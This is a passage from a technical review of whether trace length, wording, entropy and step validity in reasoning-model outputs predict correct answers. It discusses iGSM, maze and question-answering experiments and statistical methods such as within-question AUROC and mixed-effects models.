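It is less clear that forking words cause the signal. Counting words from a list of 50 may work mainly because the count approximates length, since adding it to length raised the AUROC only from 0.728 to 0.739. In other runs, a simpler list of six words, including the common word "or", did about as well as length.

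Devic and colleagues also added the forking words to the count one at a time, starting with those of highest entropy, and found that the AUROC rose until it roughly matched that of length. But each added word also makes the count track length more closely. A better test would be to count fifty equally common words with low entropy, because if that count ranked answers just as well, entropy would not be the explanation.

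### Difficulty and training as rival explanations

A simpler explanation is the difficulty of the questions. To test it, Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2-32B on 10,000 mathematics problems that another AI model had graded by difficulty. Correct traces got longer as the problems got harder, but ranking answers by trace length still worked better than guessing within each level, including the hardest. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole signal. How much it explains is still unclear, because problems with the same grade can differ in how hard they are for a particular model.

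Yi and colleagues dealt with this by comparing answers to the same problem. They took 150 problems from five mathematics tests, sampled ten answers to each from two small models, and dropped every problem on which the ten answers were all right or all wrong. On the remaining problems, incorrect answers were longer than correct ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 5,910 for the 7B version. The gap is large given that the 7B model's outputs averaged between about 5,000 and 11,400 tokens on four of the five tests. Length therefore depends on how an attempt goes as well as on the problem.

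Traces like the one that broke down into repeated "Wait"s can run to the limit, which was 16,000 tokens in Yi and colleagues' evaluations. A minority of such traces among the wrong answers could raise their average length by thousands of tokens, so a gap of this size doesn't mean that nearly every wrong answer is longer than the right ones. The result also covers only problems that the model solves some but not all of the time.

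Training might also directly create a link between length and error. In the earlier example of GRPO, each wrong answer had an advantage of about −0.58. Standard GRPO then averages over the tokens of each output, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058 per token, and one of 10,000 tokens gets only −0.000058. Training therefore discourages each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, and encourages each token more in a short right answer than in a long one.

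Devic and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by length. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO. The signal grew even without the bias, but it remained weak in both cases. The experiment does little to explain the much higher values for the 32B models.

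Those models don't settle the question either. iw-SFT-32B and OpenThinker2-32B, which have the highest averages in the table, were trained on examples of R1's traces, not by reinforcement learning, but they could have picked up the pattern from R1, which was trained with GRPO. Skywork-OR1-32B was trained by reinforcement learning without the length bias, but it started from a model that had already learned from R1.

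### Where the signal weakens or reverses

Length is a poor predictor of correctness on questions that are too hard for the model. On SuperGPQA, where the four 32B reasoning models were right 39% to 46% of the time, their AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.60 in all the runs in the table. Nemotron-7B's was 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. Devic and colleagues found that AUROC tended to fall with accuracy across their ten sets of questions. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no clear relationship between length and correctness on Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy was about 9%.

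Lucky guesses may be part of the reason. SuperGPQA is multiple choice, so some correct answers will be guesses, and their traces probably look like those of wrong answers. Suppose that length separates properly reasoned correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80, but separates lucky guesses from wrong answers no better than chance. If a third of the correct answers are guesses, the overall AUROC falls to $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.50 = 0.70$. This would fit the results for NonambigQA, where the model has to write its own short answer and can seldom guess it. OpenThinker2-32B was right only 54% of the time on that set, yet length had an AUROC of about 0.74.

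A model can make some errors without having any reason to write a longer trace. In the census questions, two people with the same age, education and job can have different incomes, so even a perfect reasoner would sometimes be wrong. OpenThinker2-32B answered about 72% of these questions correctly, and trace length predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.64.

On at least one task, longer traces went with slightly better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could read the text of an academic paper and reconstruct the diagram of causes and effects at its center. It used 292 papers. Another model graded each diagram with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed items that are valid with the share of the original diagram that was recovered.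 The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.535.

Trace length correlated positively with score for all five reasoning models with visible traces, but the correlation was distinguishable from zero only for Kimi K2 (0.168) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.163). Even for Kimi K2, trace length accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores. Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.50 in the quarter of cases with the shortest traces to 0.58 in the quarter with the longest, although the correlation was only 0.096.

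A positive relationship between trace length and score makes sense for this task, because a diagram has 25 items on average, scattered through a long paper, and a model that stops early will miss some of them. Differences between papers could also explain the relationship. Saklad and colleagues found that longer papers tended to mention more of the items outright, and that models scored much better on such papers. If longer papers also led to longer traces, length and score would rise together even if the extra reasoning contributed nothing. Some of the longest traces were long because the model QwQ-32B repeatedly made small changes to formatting.

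### Length and difficulty in mazes

If length is largely a reaction to difficulty, a long trace might at least indicate that the problem was hard. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* with mazes, whose difficulty they could measure exactly. They defined a maze's difficulty as the number of operations needed to solve it with A\*, a standard algorithm that finds a shortest path by examining the most promising squares first.

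Researchers trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written record of every A\* operation followed by the path. The mazes were 30-by-30 grids, all generated with Wilson's algorithm. If a model imitated A\* perfectly, the length of its trace would exactly measure a maze's difficulty.

On new mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A\* needed more operations. This relationship disappeared on mazes made by some other methods. The model did worst on grids with no walls, where it only had to move from the start to the goal. It solved 5 of 100 of these grids, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

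Palod and colleagues conclude that a trace's length depends on how far the problem is from the training examples, not on how much computation it requires. The empty grids support this well, since almost any pathfinding method solves them easily, but they look nothing like a maze. Palod and colleagues also argue against a correlation on the grounds that few traces on the empty grids are the same length as the A\* record. This argument is weaker, because traces that were all exactly twice as long as the record would correlate with it perfectly.

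The model also differed greatly from an ordinary reasoning model. It had about 380 million parameters and was trained only on mazes, by imitating one algorithm, without reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that length can stop tracking difficulty on unfamiliar problems, but not how often this happens in a large model with broad training. The result also concerns the difficulty of the problem rather than the correctness of the answer. The empty grids were easy, yet an answer was more likely to be wrong when its trace was very long. An unusually long trace may therefore be a good reason to doubt the answer even when it is not a sign that the problem was hard.

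### Why no fixed cutoff carries over

A reader with a single trace can't use AUROC to decide how many tokens should raise suspicion. Devic and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each model and set of questions, so it compares traces only with others from the same model and set. Combining traces from different models or tasks can weaken or even reverse the relationship between length and correctness.

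Typical lengths differ greatly between tasks. In Yi and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote an average of 1,528 tokens on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 11,382 on AIME problems. A cutoff of 5,000 tokens would pass a typical trace on the first test and reject a typical trace on the second, whether or not the answer was right. Lengths also differ between models on the same task. Ballon and colleagues found that the gpt-oss models wrote much shorter traces than the Qwen3 models, and on the causal diagrams, the median trace from Kimi K2 was about twice as long as the one from Claude Opus 4.5.

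Further training can change the typical length for a single model. The method that Yi and colleagues propose gives each answer a reward of

$$r = \alpha \cdot c - \beta\,|\ell - \ell^*|$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\ell^*$ is the length of the shortest correct answer among eight attempts at the same problem. (If none of the eight is correct, $\ell^*$ is their average length.) With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.001$, being 1,000 tokens longer than the shortest correct answer costs half of what a correct answer earns.

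On problems from the AMC, another school mathematics contest, this training cut the average length of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces from 7,414 tokens to 2,580, while accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. A trace of 5,000 tokens was shorter than average before the training and nearly twice the average after it. A reader therefore can't judge whether a trace is unusually long without knowing the usual length of traces from the same version of the model on similar questions.

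## Sound-looking steps and correct answers can come apart

A careful reader could ignore length and wording and simply follow the argument. That approach assumes that sound steps lead to a right answer and that a right answer came from sound steps. Both assumptions usually hold for easy problems. To find out how often they fail, researchers have used tasks in which a program can check each step exactly. (Automatic step checkers for ordinary prose also exist, but they make mistakes of their own.)

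### A word problem with checkable steps

Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems. It arranges things in layers, such as habitats, the animals in them and the animals' organs, and randomly sets how their quantities depend on one another. It then writes one sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question.

In one example, slightly reworded, the task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. Every result is the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16 instead of 39.

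| Quantity | Letter | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z | A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

The walruses are a distraction. The problem never mentions the number of organs per manatee, so a solver has to realize that it is needed.

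A valid trace must pass the four checks introduced earlier, which cover definitions, the quantities used, arithmetic and the final step. Puduppully and colleagues describe two errors that these checks would catch. If the last line were 21 × 16 = 15, it would fail the arithmetic check, and a reader with a calculator would notice too. If the fourth line had A + w instead of Q + w, it would fail the check on quantities, because it adds manatees to ilea. But A and Q are both 21, so the sum would still be 21 + 18 = 16 and the final answer 14. To catch this error, a reader has to remember what A stands for.

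### Right answers with invalid traces

The researchers trained a small model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level.

| Operations needed | Answers correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of those traces with no error in form or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
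| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On the hardest problems, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had invalid traces. In 384 of those traces, the form and arithmetic were correct, and the error could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. In nearly all of these, a step used the wrong quantity. No trace in the table failed because of an arithmetic error, so checking the arithmetic alone would not have revealed any of the invalid traces.

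The 31.6% includes some trivial faults. Most of the other 366 traces failed because the program could not parse them, and in one the model had merely written a capital U instead of a lowercase u. If all errors of form are ignored, about 16% of the correct answers still have a trace with a substantive error.

The answers were still correct largely by luck, which the unusual arithmetic makes more likely. With only 23 possible values, two unrelated quantities are often equal, as A and Q are in the manatee problem. Such coincidences explain 234 of the 377 cases in which a step used the wrong quantity. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Zeros are so common that a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. With ordinary arithmetic, wrong steps would lead to correct answers less often.

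Some errors are harmless in any kind of arithmetic because the wrong value cancels out. In one problem about national parks, the number of zebra paddocks is 5 more than a count of animals, and the number of cheetah runs is 9 times the difference between those two numbers. The model calculated the count as 15 instead of 6, but the difference is 5 whatever the count is, so its answer was still right.

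The full counts also show that validity itself is a strong cue to whether an answer is correct. On the hardest problems, the answer was right 94% of the time when the trace was valid and 32% when it wasn't. Someone who accepted answers with valid traces and rejected the rest would judge 79% of all answers correctly, compared with 58% for accepting everything, and the AUROC would be about 0.81. But checking validity required a program with access to the structure of each problem, so a human reader will do worse.

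Some traces that passed all four checks still led to wrong answers, including 109 at the highest level. The program checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. In one case, the model had to multiply the number of each kind of animal by the number of bones each one has, then add the results. It used the right six quantities but swapped the bone counts for crocodiles and lizards, so it answered 22 instead of 20.

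A trace with no unnecessary steps can also mislead a careful reader, because it looks planned. Earlier researchers had taken the short solutions of iGSM models as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem the same but asked about a different quantity. The model then calculated unneeded quantities more often, and 89% to 97% of these were part of the solution to the original question. Another model, trained on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, avoided unnecessary steps only 40% of the time on 15-operation problems. The lack of unnecessary steps in the original traces therefore came at least partly from the training examples and the way the questions were posed.

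These models have 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern reasoning model, and were trained only on iGSM. Answer accuracy on the hardest problems also differed by about ten points between two training runs, although the share of correct answers with valid traces was 68% in both. The study does not measure faithfulness, so an invalid trace doesn't show that the model computed nothing useful internally. The most transferable finding is probably the trend in the table, where right answers were good evidence of sound steps on familiar problems but became weaker evidence as the problems grew harder than those in training.

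### Traces that belong to another problem

A model can also write an entirely wrong trace and still answer correctly. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on iGSM problems paired with traces from other, unrelated problems. It learned to write well-formed traces about the wrong things. When asked how many bones a shark has, it defined the ingredients of canned peas and canned broth, then correctly answered 11. It wrote almost the same lines about peas and broth before correctly answering 7 to a question about newts.

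This model got 81.7% of problems right within the training range, although none of its traces was valid. A model trained to answer without a trace got 87.6% right, so the irrelevant traces didn't help. Both models did well only on short problems. At 15 operations, their accuracy was 19.9% and 24.7%, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on valid traces, which shows that relevant steps matter when the calculation is long.

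However, the steps don't have to be readable to be useful. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace. With about the first 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model still answered 74.9% of 15-operation problems correctly, three times the rate of the model with no trace. With 10% scrambled, it did as well as the model trained on clean traces. Every trace failed the checks because each began with jumbled words and symbols. A reader might wrongly conclude that such a trace was useless to the model.

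Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran similar tests on mazes. As in the maze experiment on trace length, they trained models to write out each operation of the A\* search algorithm before giving a path. A program replayed the operations and rejected the trace if any operation was illegal, such as exploring a wall, or if the trace led to a different path from the one the model gave.

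When a model trained on one type of maze found a correct path through a new maze of that type, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. In a separate test with a smaller training set, that rate fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest. The test for validity is strict because one illegal operation among thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid, and longer traces have more chances to contain one. A reader who wants a general sense of the search might accept many of the rejected traces.

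Irrelevant traces helped in the mazes but not in iGSM. A model trained on A\* records from unrelated mazes found a correct path 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on the proper records and 10.0% for a model trained on paths alone. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of the tasks. Harder iGSM problems require longer sequences of dependent calculations, while the unfamiliar mazes have different layouts but the same grid size.

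Valmeekam and colleagues also tested the effect of reinforcement learning that rewards only the solution. They trained two models further with GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek's R1, and measured each on its own type of maze.

| Training mazes | Correct paths, before and after | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Branching corridors without loops | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
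| Randomly placed walls | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |

In the random-wall mazes, training that rewarded correct answers produced many more correct paths, but the share of problems with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%. The same training slightly improved the corridor model's traces. Rewarding answers therefore doesn't always make the steps worse, but it can, and higher accuracy doesn't show whether it has.

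### Looking up an answer in a text

Few tasks have one exact standard for every step, as arithmetic and mazes do. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested question answering with a simpler kind of trace that they could check. Each trace gave the type of question and the fact in the supplied text that answers it.

Researchers trained a small Llama model on deliberately wrong reasoning traces paired with right answers. They gave it a list of Morus Hasratyan's jobs and asked where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The model cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 as the relevant fact, but still gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

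Models trained on correct traces also made such mistakes. On bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, 71.5% of the problems had a right answer after a wrong trace, and 22.6% had a right answer after a correct one. About three quarters of the right answers therefore followed a wrong trace.

The paper's best-known figure is that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. This is a share of all the problems, including those with a wrong trace, so it doesn't mean that a correct trace leads to a wrong answer 72% of the time. The figure is low partly because the models often got one of the two steps wrong.

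On these questions, it is also easy for a trace to be wrong and the answer right, because the answer is already in the text and a model can find it without using the steps it writes. On the test with the question about Hasratyan, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was right 60.3% of the time after training without any traces, 52.9% after training on correct traces and 63.9% after training on wrong ones. An 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after training on wrong traces (79.3%) than on correct ones (82.0%). Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to larger models or other kinds of task.

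In the same study, 100 people rated four types of trace, with 25 people rating each type. They found the two-part traces easiest to follow, scoring them between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 for clarity and related qualities, while raw traces from DeepSeek's R1 scored between 3.3 and 3.5. Yet most of the models tested gave their most accurate answers after training on R1's traces and their least accurate after training on the two-part traces.

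### A right result and a wrong answer

The written reasoning can also reach the right result while the model states a wrong answer, as in trace C of the 16/64 example. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, found a case in the output of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In the problem, Grady has 20 red and 15 blue cubes and gives Gage two fifths of the red ones and a third of the blue ones. The question is how many cubes Gage has in total "if Gage had 10 red numbered cubes and 12 blue numbered cubes". The expected answer is 35, which is the 8 red and 5 blue cubes he receives plus the 22 he already had.

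Most of the trace uses the other reading, in which 10 and 12 are the numbers of cubes after the gift and the total is 22. The model switches near the end, partly because the fractions would otherwise have no purpose: "The problem probably wants me to use all the steps." The trace ends with the conclusion that the total should be 35 rather than 22. But the answer section returns to the rejected reading, stating that Gage has 10 red and 12 blue cubes after the gift, and gives a wrong answer.

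A reader who judged only the trace's conclusion would have approved a wrong answer. Comparing that conclusion with the stated answer takes seconds and would have revealed the mismatch, but not which of the two was right. The researchers call such cases rare. This trace is also not a good example of sound reasoning, because the model chose the right interpretation by guessing what the problem's author wanted.

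Chen, Liu and their colleagues studied attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes new ones. Three annotators checked 100 solutions to school arithmetic problems for a pattern in which attention moves steadily forward through the trace as the model writes its answer. They found it in 48 of the 50 correct solutions and 4 of the 50 incorrect ones. In the cube problem, attention was scattered. The pattern may be a useful signal, but readers can't see it in the text.

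### Good arguments with one bad part

Most wrong answers don't involve such a mismatch, and many follow an orderly argument. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) describes a scoring method that deliberately ignores whether statements are true. It labels each sentence by its role, such as evidence, claim or self-check. A chain of thought scores well when its sentences form recognizable parts of an argument and lead from support to conclusion, and badly when it repeatedly raises doubts.

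Across 7 models and 39 tests, average scores correlated strongly with accuracy ($r = 0.74$). But this correlation is across whole tests, and hard tests may make both the answers less accurate and the arguments less orderly. Kim and Yang also chose the scoring rules that gave the highest correlation with accuracy, which probably inflates it somewhat. When individual answers were compared, right answers scored on average only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than wrong ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

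Kim and Yang sorted the exceptions, in which a well-structured argument leads to a wrong answer, by cause. The manatee problem, whose right answer is 14, can illustrate four of these causes.

| Type of error | How it might look in the manatee problem | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Misread question | Takes "3 more than" to mean "3 times" | 1 |
| False premise | Assumes that the ileum doesn't count as an organ | 4 |
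| Calculation error | Writes 21 × 16 = 15 in the last step | 15 |
| Wrong final selection | Works out 14 but reports the organs per manatee | 16 |

After the misreading, the model would correctly calculate that a marsh has 8 manatees, a manatee has 8 salivary glands and 3 organs, and the marsh has 1 organ (all as remainders after division by 23). Each later step follows from the one before. A reader can find the calculation error and the wrong selection in the trace, but has to go back to the original question to find the misreading. The false premise is even harder to find, because the reader has to know something that is in neither the trace nor the question. Kim and Yang also list outdated knowledge, where a premise used to be true.

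When Kim and Yang rewarded a small model for structure and length but not for accuracy, it wrote well-organized but factually irrelevant reasoning. Rewarding structure seemed to help when they also rewarded accuracy. The model scored 84.7% on school arithmetic with all three rewards, compared with 77.9% when they rewarded only accuracy and length.

### Traces that are hard to use

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested a version of the idea that the most accurate models give the clearest explanations, using 84,396 traces from 12 open models. They gave a much weaker model the opening part of a trace and recorded whether it then reached the right answer. A trace scored well if the weaker model succeeded on average across openings of many lengths.

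The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 81% of the time but came 11th of 12 on this measure of legibility, apparently because its concise traces skip steps that a weaker model needs. The evidence that more accurate models are generally less legible is much weaker. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third for legibility. Roytburg and colleagues report an overall correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and legibility, but the rank correlation across the 12 models they list is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

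The study also doesn't measure how well people understand the traces, which Roytburg and colleagues say could differ. It does suggest that errors models make naturally are harder to find than planted ones. When a small model had to pick out incorrect mathematics traces from GPT-OSS-120B, its F1 score was 0.83 for errors the researchers had planted and 0.47 for errors GPT-OSS-120B had made itself. The natural errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, so those problems were probably harder too.

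### What finding an error is worth

Following the argument is still of some use. In both iGSM and the corridor mazes, nearly all correct answers to familiar problems came with valid traces. Evidence from larger models also supports this. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times, so at least one argument had to be wrong. But the strongest reasoning models rarely did this.

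A definite error in a trace is evidence that the answer is wrong. On the hardest iGSM problems, 58% of all answers were right, compared with 32% of those where the program found a fault in the trace. A reader who finds an error can also point to the faulty step, and other people can check the objection without reading the rest.

Finding no error in a trace is weaker evidence than finding one, because a single bad step makes a trace invalid, while showing that it is valid requires checking every step, the premises, the reading of the question, and whether the conclusion matches the stated answer. Suppose that 40 of 100 traces are invalid, and that a reader finds the fault in half of them and never objects to a valid trace. All 20 of the reader's objections are right, but 20 of the 80 remaining traces are also invalid, and the reader can't tell which. The participants in the experiment on false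 trust who accepted more than half of the wrong answers after reading the full trace were in roughly this position.

Even a definite error in a trace is better evidence that the reasoning is flawed than that the answer is wrong. An objection matters most when the final answer depends on the faulty step and nothing later in the trace corrects it. Such an error is enough to reject a mathematical proof even if the theorem is true, because the reader asked for the steps.

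## How to test whether a cue separates right from wrong

Many studies of entropy, wording and length leave doubts because they use one trace per question, too few questions, or labels from a judge that knew the answer. A researcher can avoid most of these problems by planning the test in advance. This means defining the cue before looking at results, labeling the answers by a method that ignores the cue, and sampling many traces for each question. The researcher then compares traces for the same question, controls for length, and reports AUROC with a confidence interval that reflects the number of questions. Finally, the researcher repeats the test on models and tasks that weren't used to choose the cue.

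### Fix the cue before looking

The claim that a "wait" near the end is a bad sign is too vague to test until the researcher decides which words count, where the end begins, whether to use a raw count or a rate per 1,000 tokens, and how to handle traces that hit the token limit. Each choice left open gives the researcher another chance to find a pattern by luck. If someone tries 20 worthless versions of a cue, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a significance test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

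Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, ran a stricter test of whether signals from the first 512 tokens, such as entropy, help predict whether two small models will solve a mathematics problem. Bulut wrote down the signals, the statistical model and the criterion for success before seeing the outcomes used to judge them, then tested once on 17 problems set aside for this purpose. A baseline given only the problem and which model was answering had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding the early signals raised this to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the signals failed the test. Bulut acknowledges that, with so few problems, the result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

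Hand-picked examples are weak evidence that a cue works, because whoever picks them already knows which traces are right. Suppose a worthless cue favors the right trace in half of all pairs of one right and one wrong trace. An author with ten pairs to choose from has about a 95% chance of finding at least three where the cue favors the right trace. Published on their own, those three would look like consistent evidence. Examples can show how a cue is supposed to work, but they are more informative if the author draws them at random.

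### Keep the answer key away from the cue

A program can usually label correctness without the trace by comparing the final answer with the answer key. Whoever marks the cue shouldn't have the key, especially if the cue takes judgment, such as whether a model really revised a claim. This precaution hardly matters when a program counts the word "wait".

Suppose a behavior appears in half of all traces, right and wrong alike. A judge labels the clear 80% of traces correctly, but in the doubtful 20% it marks the behavior as present if the answer is right and absent if it is wrong. The judge will then mark the behavior in 60% of right traces and 40% of wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.60 for a cue that carries no information about correctness.

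The judge that labeled the calibration traces in the study by Nyandwi and colleagues had the answer key, so its mistakes may follow the key. Such mistakes can enlarge the difference between right and wrong traces. Nyandwi and colleagues flipped 5% to 20% of the labels at random and found that the main ranking of behaviors did not change much, but this check doesn't address the problem because random mistakes usually shrink the difference.

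Human readers also need to be blinded to whether a trace is right or wrong. A reader who knows that a trace failed will look for a step to blame, and a trace of 300 steps nearly always contains something that looks suspicious. A blinded reader gets right and wrong traces in random order, unlabeled, and the reader's marks are recorded before the outcomes are revealed. Removing the final answer helps, although many traces also state it earlier.

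In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) blinded an automatic judge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet diagram each trace and mark abandoned attempts, without giving it the answers or asking whether the trace was correct. A judge that can solve the problem may still work out which traces are wrong, so asking it afterwards to guess which answers were right would show how well the blinding worked.

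### How pooling can reverse a result

Suppose a researcher samples 100 traces for an easy question and 100 for a hard one, and sorts them into short and long.

| Question | Short traces that are right | Long traces that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both together | 76 of 100 (76%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

Long traces are correct more often than short ones on each question, but much less often when the researcher pools the two questions. This happens because 80 of the 100 long traces come from the hard question, where most answers are wrong whatever their length. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

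Both results are true, but they apply to different decisions. A reader who can't tell which questions are hard should put more trust in a short trace, while one choosing between two attempts at the same question should prefer the longer trace. The pooled result also depends on the mix of questions, so it may change on another test even if the model behaves the same way.

AUROC can reverse in the same way. If the cue is "longer is better", its AUROC is 0.55 on the easy question, 0.54 on the hard one and 0.33 for the pooled traces. Bulut gives a formula that shows why:

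$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong trace pairs in which both traces answer the same question. In the example, it is 2,835 of 9,639 pairs, or 29%. The AUROC is 0.54 within questions and 0.24 between them, so the overall AUROC is 0.29 × 0.54 + 0.71 × 0.24, or about 0.33.

With more questions, $\lambda$ becomes very small. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 258 mathematics and science questions, with 512 answers to each question from each model. Only about 1% of the pairs came from the same question. Ranking answers by low average entropy gave a pooled AUROC of 0.707, but 0.509 for pairs from the same question. Low entropy mostly identified questions that were easy for the model. If a study has only one trace per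 question, $\lambda$ is zero and the AUROC includes no comparison between attempts at the same question.

A high AUROC pooled across problems doesn't show that a cue detects anything about the quality of an attempt. On 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted whether each answer was right from the share of other attempts at the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This predictor ignores the trace, yet it had an AUROC of 0.873.

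Bulut also reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal activations after four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its average within-problem AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing, on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports a sharp drop in performance when predictors rank attempts at the same question.

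Keeping the training and test questions separate stops a classifier from memorizing particular questions, but the classifier can still learn what hard questions look like in general. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) separated its questions this way and reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 from full responses. However, it had only three answers to each of 86 questions, and for most questions the three were all right or all wrong, so it couldn't reliably compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

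### Subtracting question means

The most direct solution is to calculate an AUROC for each question that has both right and wrong answers, and then average them. The choice of weights can change the result. Zhou and colleagues found an average of 0.532 for low entropy when every question counted equally, and 0.509 when every pair of one right and one wrong answer counted equally. Weighting by pairs gives the most weight to questions with an even split of right and wrong answers, because they have the most pairs.

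Another method subtracts each question's average from both the cue and the outcome. Let $x_{qi}$ be the cue for trace $i$ of question $q$, and let $y_{qi}$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The residuals are

$$\tilde{x}_{qi} = x_{qi} - \bar{x}_q, \qquad \tilde{y}_{qi} = y_{qi} - \bar{y}_q$$

and the within-question correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum \tilde{x}_{qi}\,\tilde{y}_{qi}}{\sqrt{\sum \tilde{x}_{qi}^2 \,\sum \tilde{y}_{qi}^2}}$$

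In the invented example, let $x$ be 1 for a long trace and 0 for a short one. The easy question has averages of 0.20 for $x$ and 0.91 for $y$, so a long trace with a right answer has residuals of 0.80 and 0.09. Over all 200 traces, the products of the residuals sum to 2.4, and their squares sum to 32 for the cue $x$ and 28.35 for the outcome $y$. The correlation is therefore +0.08, whereas the ordinary correlation, without subtracting the averages, is −0.34. Dividing 2.4 by 32 gives 0.075, so long traces are on average 7.5 percentage points more accurate than short ones on the same question, halfway between the 5-point gap on the easy question and the 10-point gap on the hard one.

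Feng and colleagues used this method on ten models, with 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. They dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, since the outcome residuals for those questions are all zero. For most models, right answers had shorter traces than wrong answers to the same question, and a smaller share of the text reviewed earlier work.

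Temperature could still be a confounder in that design. For nearly all the models, the 16 traces were sampled at four temperatures, and temperature can affect both a trace's style and its accuracy. Subtracting question means doesn't remove these differences. A study could remove them by using one temperature or by subtracting a separate mean for each combination of question and temperature.

A mixed-effects model is a regression that gives each question its own starting level. For right and wrong answers, it takes the form

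$$\log\frac{P(y_{qi}=1)}{1-P(y_{qi}=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{qi} + u_q, \qquad u_q \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The term $u_q$ raises or lowers those odds for the whole question, and $\beta_1$ is the effect of the cue after that adjustment. In the invented example, the odds of a right answer are 2.1 times as high for long traces as for short ones on the easy question, and 1.7 times on the hard one. A good estimate of $\beta_1$ would lie between the logarithms of these numbers, 0.54 and 0.75.

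The usual version of this model assumes that $u_q$ is unrelated to the cue. This is questionable here because hard questions often have longer traces. With few traces per question, $\beta_1$ can then include some of the effect of difficulty. Adding the question's average cue value $\bar{x}_q$ as another predictor largely prevents this. Feng and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model without that predictor, and its results closely matched those from the residuals.

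### Length and other simple rivals

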